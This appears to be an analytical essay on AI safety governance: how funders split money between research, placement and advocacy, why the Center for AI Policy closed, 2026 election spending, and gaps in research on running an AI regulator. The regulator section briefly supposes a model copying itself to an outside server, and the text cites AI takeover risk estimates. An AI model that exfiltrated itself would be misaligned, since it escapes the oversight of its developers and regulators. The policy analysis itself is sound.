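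The count is evidence against the claim that urgency filled the field with advocates, but it is a poor measure of placement. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office would not appear in it, and one at a think tank would probably count as a researcher because of the word "fellow". Horizon's own staff would fall under field-building. At about that time Horizon had more than 85 fellows and alumni, which exceeds Green-Lowe's total for advocates, though not all of them worked on AI. A count from a single year also can't show whether the mix changed as timelines shortened.

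### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP shut down later in 2025 for lack of money. It had drafted a bill to require licences and independent audits for advanced AI and to give the government emergency powers, and smaller bills on subjects such as whistleblowers. According to a former staff member, it held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years and ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 of them. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, and three cited its support in press releases.

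The former staff member admits that nobody really knows what this work achieved. CAIP was building relationships for a moment that hadn't yet come, so the lack of a law proves little. A count of meetings also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

The account gives three possible reasons for the closure. One is that CAIP wasn't effective enough. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two founding members left early. The other two are that funders demanded too much of advocacy groups and that funders were biased towards research. The former staff member at first blamed the funders more, but shifted some of the blame to CAIP after people who knew the funding world said CAIP's own shortcomings were the main problem.

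Green-Lowe blames the funders' backgrounds. He reviewed the staff of five AI safety grantmakers and, after giving partial credit for limited experience, found the equivalent of 19 people with research backgrounds and five with experience of political advocacy. This imbalance could have led the grantmakers to undervalue advocates. But a funder who already thought research was more useful would also have hired researchers, so the ratio can't show whether the staff's backgrounds caused the preference for research or resulted from it.

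Some funders did pay for advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP more than once, and Open Philanthropy gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a larger advocacy group with more policy experience. CAIP therefore seems to have closed more because funders set a high bar for advocacy groups than because they refused to fund advocacy in general, though such a high bar would also help explain why the field had so few advocates.

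### How tax law favours research

American tax law treats research and lobbying differently. Most think tanks and research groups are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. These charities may not support or oppose candidates, and they may do only limited lobbying. Under one common way of setting the limit, a charity that spends $1 million a year may spend up to $175,000 of it on lobbying, and no charity may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying. A full and fair analysis of a policy generally doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion.

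A group organised under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit for its cause and take part in elections, as long as election work isn't its main activity. Donors can't deduct their gifts to it. Private foundations have to supervise how such a group uses their grants and can't pay for its election work, and many donor-advised funds and employers' matching schemes can't give to it.

The difference in cost is large for a rich donor. Someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity in 2026 can't deduct the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of their income. Deducting the other $975,000 at the maximum rate of 35% saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give a lobbying group only $658,750.

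A foundation could believe that transformative AI was three years away and still put most of its money into research, because research is easier to fund. So the lack of advocates isn't good evidence that funders thought they had plenty of time.

### Sorting the grants

The most widely repeated estimate is that advocacy receives less than 3% of AI safety funding. The former CAIP staff member produced it by looking through public grants, and found that under 2% went to direct 501(c)(4)-type advocacy. Because funders don't report everything, the estimate ranged from 1% to 15%. Someone who knew the field suggested 2.5%, which would be about $20 million of an assumed $800 million a year.

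That total includes technical safety research, so the percentage doesn't show how funders divide their governance money. Coefficient Giving's governance team alone directed over $140 million in 2025. If the $20 million estimate is about right, it equals roughly a seventh of that amount and a smaller share of all governance funding. The estimate also leaves out charities that campaign for public attention but do little lobbying.

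No funder seems to have published a breakdown by placement, advocacy, drafted policy and research. A rough one is possible for some of the best-documented governance grants from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The rule used here is to sort each grant by what it mainly paid for, and to split it equally if it paid for both training and research:

- The three grants to CSET, worth $101.92 million, count as research.
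- Two grants to RAND, of $5.5 million and $10.5 million, count half as research and half as placement. A further $6 million for RAND's centre on technology and security policy counts as research.
- The $11.8 million that Horizon received from Good Ventures counts as placement. The money for the first class of fellows is left out, in case some of it appears in both totals.
- The $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation counts as advocacy.

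| Period | Research | Placement | Advocacy | Drafted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2021 | $101.9 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2022 onwards | $14.0 million | $19.8 million | $3.0 million | $0 |

The table can't show that placement crowded out research. Placement's share of the money in the table rises from zero to 54%, which fits the hypothesis, but these are the grants that attracted attention, often because they put people near power, and they are a small part of what the funder spent. Total funding also grew, so a larger share for placement doesn't mean that research received less.

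The result also depends heavily on CSET. Open Philanthropy wanted the centre to prepare people for government as well as publish research, and two of the centre's leaders went on to work in the White House. Counting half of CSET's money as placement would raise placement's share of the table's total from 14% to 51%. The table shows zero for drafted policy because none of these grants was mainly for drafting, but think tank staff often draft policy as part of other work.

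Grants from 2025 suggest the opposite. A 2026 appeal for more lobbying money reports three policy grants among the 158 on Coefficient Giving's list of featured AI grants, and a reader then named five more it had missed. Of these eight, five went to research organisations, and one each to a policy fellowship, an advocacy group and a centre that trains journalists. This list of eight is also incomplete, and it gives a small grant the same weight as a large one. Together, the two sets of grants provide weak support for a shift towards placement after 2021 and almost none for a shift towards advocacy.

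### Election money in 2026

Political spending grew quickly in 2026, mostly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Gage puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. Of that, groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million, and AI safety groups and populist critics of the industry spent $44.4 million. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives a total of $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI together. About $170 million of that came from cryptocurrency, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to Gage's figure.

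Donation totals are much higher. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders. The total includes donations from Anthropic, which favours more regulation, and money that the recipients hadn't spent or couldn't use on elections.

Most of the early spending went to primaries. The two largest networks were Leading the Future, which took money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing one New York candidate, Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act.

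The industry network Leading the Future had started with more than $100 million but then reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff revolted, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The network finished with more than $20 million unspent.

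The $44.4 million is more than twice the estimate for a year of direct advocacy in 2025, so the 3% figure is probably out of date. But the larger sum doesn't show that foundations moved money from research to politics. Gage traces much of it to AI company staff, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, but Sledge notes the condition that none of it pay for election work. Charities that Coefficient Giving supports can't legally spend money on these races either.

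The donors had motives besides timelines. Several told Curi that they mainly feared industry money would frighten politicians into silence. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, started giving after he saw Leading the Future raise money. A funder with long timelines could have reacted the same way to a rival's $100 million.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two populist groups opposed ten candidates, all of whom lost. Most of those ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing.

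Lobbying remained much more one-sided than election spending. OpenAI spent $2.99 million on federal lobbying in 2025, almost ten times the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent. Eleven large technology companies spent a combined $105 million, which advocates often compare with that $310,000, but the companies' total also includes lobbying on taxes, privacy and many other subjects.

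### Whether the field needs more advocates

Green-Lowe argues for changing the ratio by analogy with building work. A surveyor can make 1,000 builders more productive, but a crew of two should spend its time building. He thinks research mostly helps by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when there are so few of them. Many papers are even further from changing anything, because someone must first turn the idea into a proposal, draft the text and persuade a politician. He would put perhaps 10% or 20% of the field's staff into drafting and related work, and most of the others into advocacy.

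This argument depends on how much research and advocacy each add to progress. Suppose progress is proportional to *R*^*b* × *A*^*a*, where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the number of advocates, and *b* and *a* measure how much each kind of work adds. If everyone costs the same, the best ratio of researchers to advocates is *b*/*a*. A ratio of 3.6 is right only if a 1% increase in researchers does 3.6 times as much good as a 1% increase in advocates. Nobody has measured either effect, so the count alone can't show that the field has too many researchers.

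Research can also reach officials without an advocate's help. Alstott and his RAND colleagues gave the White House written suggestions for Biden's order, and an expert placed in government can use what they already know. But Green-Lowe reports meeting staff in at least five congressional offices who were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. More papers wouldn't have helped them, because they had never heard the basic facts.

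Short timelines strengthen the case for advocacy if research takes years to affect policy. The former CAIP staff member complains that many funders seem to act as if transformative AI were decades away, and asks whether putting nearly everything into research makes sense if such AI could arrive within five years. The staff count supports this complaint better than Coefficient Giving's writing since 2025 does. Its leaders say they have been preparing for short timelines, and their governance grants could still favour research for legal reasons or because few advocacy groups meet their standards.

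Critics of rapid expansion worry that advocacy can do harm. A weak research project usually just wastes money, but a clumsy campaign can turn one party against an issue or put a bad rule into law. Funders have also worried that a poor advocacy group will use up the limited time officials have for AI, leaving less for better groups.

Green-Lowe thinks these risks are manageable. He recommends hiring staff from both parties and seeking sponsors from both for every bill, and estimates that about four hours of training is enough to stop most advocates from sounding partisan. CAIP's model bill included an office to keep its technical thresholds up to date. He also criticized advocates who pushed for Biden's executive order, because an order has no sponsors from the other party and this one made later laws harder to pass.

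The 2026 elections suggest that polarisation is harder to avoid than four hours of training would imply. Public First backed candidates from both parties, but its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. Gage says one aim of the populist groups is to make the Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies. If they succeed, a law may be easier to pass in 2027 but harder to keep after the next change of power. But the issue was becoming partisan anyway, and advocates couldn't have prevented that by staying out of politics.

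The 2026 essay that calls political will the bottleneck recommends at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many. It argues that companies and governments already know of many cheap safety measures and aren't using them. For example, US DNA suppliers still have no legal duty to screen orders for dangerous sequences. It counts about 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed superhuman AI or the loss of human control over it, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three who had promoted serious legislation. It also cites a European watchdog's finding that 84 of 97 high-level European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

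For the balance of staff, though, the essay relies on Green-Lowe's figure of 3.6. So does the former CAIP staff member, who suggests that 5 is more realistic but offers no new count. Three arguments for more advocates therefore depend on one unpublished list. AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 put advocacy, policy and governance at the top of their priorities, but the survey doesn't show how well that work would succeed.

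Some of the essay's critics doubt that the known measures would be enough even if everyone adopted them. The policy writer Dean Ball fears that governments would act too early and lock in the wrong approach. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has warned that raising the alarm without concrete proposals can backfire, for example by inspiring people to start new AI companies. The essay's reply to Ngo is that advocates now have plenty of proposals, but many of them have not yet been drafted in detail.

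Ryan Greenblatt's objection is the most useful for a funder. The essay had used his estimate that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, which would depend heavily on how well governments carried out the agreement. The essay's author changed the 7% figure to 19% and answered that deeper political will would itself improve implementation. Political will might produce bigger budgets and stricter laws, but inspectors would still need to know what to measure.

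## The published research on how an AI regulator would work

Green-Lowe counted far more researchers than advocates on the field's staff, but the count doesn't cover what the researchers studied. A think tank can publish for years on AI forecasts and chip supply chains without working out who would inspect an AI lab. If urgency drew funders away from slow work on institutions, there should be gaps in the published research as well as in staffing.

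### What a regulator has to settle

Suppose a company tells New York, under the RAISE Act, that one of its models copied itself to an outside server. State officials then face some practical questions:

- **Legal powers:** Can they order the company to shut the model down, or only ask for details?
- **Access to information:** Can they read the model's logs, or must they accept the company's summary?
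- **Inspection:** Who examines the model, and with which tests?
- **Staffing and pay:** Does the state employ anyone who could understand the logs, at a salary such a person would accept?
- **Enforcement:** What happens if the company reported late or lied?
- **Appeals:** Who hears the company's objections, and does the model keep running in the meantime?
- **Budget:** Who pays for the investigation?
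- **Capture:** Does the investigator hope to work for the company next year? A captured regulator serves the industry it is supposed to oversee.

### Licences and private regulators

Researchers have written a lot about a regulator's legal powers. Many proposals borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a new drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. *Certified Safe* (2024) applies this model, known as approval regulation, to the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before a big training run and again before release. Three of the report's recommendations are urgent for anyone who wants such a system within a few years, and four more have to follow before a regulator applies it to frontier models, an example of what Ord calls serial depth.

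Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell were more doubtful in their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?* A frontier model is harder to define as a product than a drug, which is fixed and which doctors can test in trials. Several companies may modify the model, and nobody understands the possible harms well enough to estimate how likely they are. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with lighter rules might solve some of these problems.

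Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed an alternative in their 2019 paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete on price and method, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that got poor results.

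This would help with staffing, because a private firm can pay AI engineers market salaries. But AI companies would have reason to choose the most lenient regulator, so the government would still need staff who could recognise when a regulator was lenient.

Congress is now considering something similar. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Trahan in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. A new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors and write the rules on their conflicts of interest, their applications and the minimum content of their assessments. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions section. The bill therefore describes the private auditors'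 role much more clearly than the government office that would supervise them.

### Information, audits and enforcement

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock discuss at length how a government can find out what AI companies are doing. They distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish information, from reporting rules, which make companies send it to an agency in confidence. Outsiders can check published information, but confidential reports can include trade secrets and dangerous details. Winter and Bullock would leave reporting to the federal government because most states can't handle such material securely. They estimate that the reporting rule proposed under Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

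Next, an auditor would judge whether a company's safety policy was good enough and whether the company followed it. Both checks are necessary because a company can follow a weak policy.

An auditor's findings also depend on access. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending questions to a model isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can also examine its inner workings, training data and documentation can attack it more effectively and learn why it fails.

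New York City's experience shows that an audit law can achieve little without enforcement. Since 2023 the city has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. The 2024 study *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it lets employers decide whether their tools fall under it. Illinois, whose audit requirement starts in 2028, could face the same problem. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies inside companies, adds that if nobody builds the capacity to act on rules, they can produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company completes the paperwork and changes little else.

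### AI orders that agencies did not carry out

The best evidence on governance capacity comes from *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023). Lawrence, Cui and Ho identified 45 requirements in two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020, then searched public records in late 2022 for signs that agencies had met them. They could confirm implementation of fewer than 40%.

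That doesn't mean agencies ignored the other 60%. For 26 of the 45 requirements, Lawrence and colleagues couldn't tell either way, often because the text set no deadline or didn't require agencies to publish anything. The clearer cases were still discouraging:

- Of 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, 36 (88%) hadn't done so. The Department of Energy did publish one, with "None" in every section.
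- At least 47% of agencies hadn't published a list of their own uses of AI. The figure was 76% when the study counted all 220 agencies and sub-agencies that the order might cover.
- The act set four deadlines and the government missed all of them. One was for estimating how many AI specialists each agency needed.

The Department of Health and Human Services did much better, identifying 11 laws that let it regulate AI and four planned regulatory actions. Lawrence and colleagues attribute this to the department's earlier strategic planning, which supports the view that capacity takes time to build.

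The researchers blame vague instructions as well as a lack of staff and leadership. The White House never made clear which agencies had to publish plans, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee, they got no answer. Better drafting could fix the vague instructions quickly, but hiring experts takes longer.

The study covers how agencies use AI and plan to regulate it, so it can't show how well an agency would inspect a frontier laboratory. But many agencies didn't manage to publish a list, which is much easier than inspecting a laboratory.

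Stanford HAI's January 2025 paper *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* checked whether agencies had appointed chief AI officers and published compliance plans under Biden's orders. FedScoop reports that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency, commissioned the paper.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI policy documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. It found that North Carolina's agencies had to keep track of the AI systems they used and notify people affected by them. But nobody could enforce the duty to notify in court, and procedures for challenging a decision were only advisory. This research is about citizens appealing against the government's AI, whereas a frontier regulator would mostly hear appeals from companies.

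### Staff, money and capture

Researchers have documented the staff shortage better than they have worked out how to end it. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020 and less than 2% into government. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (January 2024) quoted an industry representative who called $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute "inadequate", and a consultant who said it was already hard to persuade Silicon Valley engineers to work for the government. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) says regulatory capacity is probably fundamental to any system that can keep up with AI, but leaves it to others to determine how best to develop that capacity.

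The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a research centre that an outside organisation would run for the government. Such centres don't have to follow civil service pay scales, so they can compete for engineers more easily.

Hiring from AI companies also brings political trouble. Axios reported that Collin Burns, who was director of CAISI for only days in April 2026, had come from Anthropic and that the administration had pushed him out.

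Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them described companies influencing which issues policymakers consider. Two cases from 2026 fit that description. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* (2026) objected that a planned working group on AI oversight would reportedly include only officials and companies. The next month, OpenAI published its own design for federal regulation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released the design the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. OpenAI wanted a stronger CAISI, as do many independent researchers, so a company's support doesn't prove that a proposal is bad. But if nobody else has a detailed design ready,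 legislators may start from the industry's.

### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

CAIP, the advocacy group that closed in 2025, tried to answer most of these questions in one text. Its 2024 model bill would create a new agency, whose head the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, in *RTFB*, went through the bill section by section. A company that wanted to build a potentially dangerous model would go through these steps:

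1. The company applies for separate permits to assemble the hardware, train the model, keep the finished model and release it.
2. Three randomly chosen judges from the agency have 60 days to score each application, with help from private technical experts. They can demand outside audits or insurance.
3. If they refuse, the company can go to an appeal board and then to the courts.
4. Anyone who knowingly trains the model after a refusal commits a felony and faces 10 to 25 years in prison.

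The bill also includes an Office of Standards, whose only job is to follow changes in AI and update the technical thresholds. To prevent capture, senior officials may not own shares in AI companies or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, and they may not lobby for three years after leaving. The agency must publish any exceptions it grants, and citizens can formally protest its decisions and get a timely reply. A deputy administrator for the public interest can investigate misconduct inside the agency.

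Some of these answers conflict. The agency could pay 150% of normal base salaries for many jobs, which would help it attract experts, but the three-year rule would keep many of the best-qualified people out of senior posts. Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to Britain's taskforce, could not have made a similar move into the agency's leadership. Mowshowitz worried about officials moving between industry and government but also thought the rule might be too harsh. One reader he quotes feared that confidentiality rules could stop the public-interest deputy from speaking out.

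The bill leaves the agency to set the permit fees and the number of points an application needs. The agency would have 12 months to define the most dangerous class of systems and 30 months to decide the conditions for releasing them. Mowshowitz worried that companies could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would get it approved, and that officials could use their discretion to favour insiders. A political professional he consulted praised the drafting but thought it was a serious mistake to create a new agency instead of using an existing one. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the whole permit system unconstitutional.

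In the 2025 version of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) proposal, private auditors would check a developer's safeguards, and a Frontier AI Administration would review the audits before issuing release permits. Developers who spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Green-Lowe estimated that CAIP's policies would cost the government about $60 million a year, six times CAISI's budget, and would cost the industry about $1 billion.

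Advocacy and institutional research overlap in this history. An advocacy group produced one of the most detailed designs for an AI regulator, and most of the field's institutional donors declined to fund the group.

### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance has six subject areas:

1. technical AI governance, such as model evaluations and ways to track computing power
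2. policy development
3. policies for frontier companies, including incident reporting and outside audits
4. international governance
5. law, including liability and drafting
6. strategic analysis, including AI timelines

None of the six is about running a regulator, but several are broad enough to include it. Under policy development, Open Philanthropy wanted proposals detailed enough for policymakers to debate and implement. It also invited researchers to study how governments had managed earlier dangerous technologies, and to work out what a policy would need before it could succeed. Someone who wanted to study how to staff an AI inspectorate could reasonably have applied.

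Of the seven papers the funder lists as examples of research it could fund, only *Frontier AI Regulation* is mainly about what a regulator would do. Most of the others are about chips, trends in computing power or the abilities of models. First grants typically last one or two years, which is long enough to study pay scales but perhaps not to follow a new regulator through its first enforcement cases.

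### Where the research is strong and where it is thin

The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on prominent work, and a full count of the literature might change them.

| Question | What exists | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Licensing schemes, FDA comparisons, regulatory markets | Good |
| Access to information | Reporting rules, whistleblower protection, auditors' access | Good |
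| Inspection | Many tests for models, less on who would use them and how often | Mixed |
| Enforcement | Studies of hiring audits and federal agencies, little on frontier developers | Mixed |
| Capture | Descriptions of industry influence, few tests of which safeguards work | Mixed |
| Staffing and pay | Good evidence of a shortage, few detailed remedies | Thin |
| Appeals | Work on citizens' rights, little on companies' appeals apart from the model bill | Thin |
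| Budget | Complaints about underfunding and a few cost estimates | Thin |

### Whether urgency crowded out this work

Research can receive a smaller share of the money without being crowded out. Suppose a hypothetical funder's governance budget grows from $10 million to $40 million while its spending on research grows from $8 million to $20 million. Research's share has fallen from 80% to 50%, but researchers have two and a half times as much money. Placement and advocacy have crowded out research only if research would otherwise have received more than $20 million.

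If urgency caused the gaps, we would expect funders to have rejected proposals on institutions for being too slow, and more often as their timelines shortened. Only their rejection records could show this directly, and no major funder seems to have published them. The public evidence weakly suggests otherwise. Winter and Bullock, whose institute these funders have supported, treat the chance of short timelines as a reason to build institutions, and argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money on preparing. Urgency can evidently motivate this kind of research, though funders may still have funded too little of it.

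Academic incentives are another possible cause. A scholar may gain more from a general theory than from a study of inspectors' salaries. For example, *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) offers policymakers a framework for deliberating about AI based on philosophical ideas of freedom, but doesn't design an agency. One paper isn't enough evidence, but researchers could compare the subjects chosen by academics with and without AI safety funding. If both groups neglect staffing and budgets, the funders' urgency is unlikely to be the main reason. Open Philanthropy could also publish how many applications it received on each subject. A shortage of applications would suggest that researchers' incentives are the cause, whereas the funder would be the more likely cause if it had rejected many good ones.

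Researchers also had no frontier AI regulator to study. The first AI safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers. That began to change in 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials cleared a broad launch in July. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) reported that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Researchers can now study these decisions, but without knowing the rules behind them. If the lack of a regulator was the problem, work on inspection and enforcement should grow once New York and Illinois start applying their laws. The lack of a regulator doesn't explain well why there is so little work on pay and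 budgets, since researchers could have studied those at other agencies.

Doubt about whether regulation would help may explain the lack of draft bills before 2023. It could also explain the gaps in research on institutions, as could urgency. From 2023, Open Philanthropy's governance staff became more confident about some policies and began to expect transformative AI sooner. The funder should then have asked for more detailed policy work if doubt had been the obstacle, and less if urgency had been. The request for proposals, which cites *Frontier AI Regulation* and so came after Muehlhauser's list of policies, called for a good deal of detail. This is only slight evidence for doubt, because a request doesn't show which grants followed.

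Some of the missing work may exist outside this funding network. Scholars of public administration have studied agency staffing for decades. Lawrence and colleagues cite an analysis of 22,000 federal regulations, which found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and heavy workloads held up presidents' priorities. Before paying for more research, a funder could look for such work and ask the people who draft AI bills whether they have read it. In 2023, Lawrence and colleagues recommended clear mandates and more money for expertise. Three years later, the FRONTIER Act's drafters gave one line to creating the post that would carry out much of the law, which suggests that getting research used may be as much of a problem as producing it.
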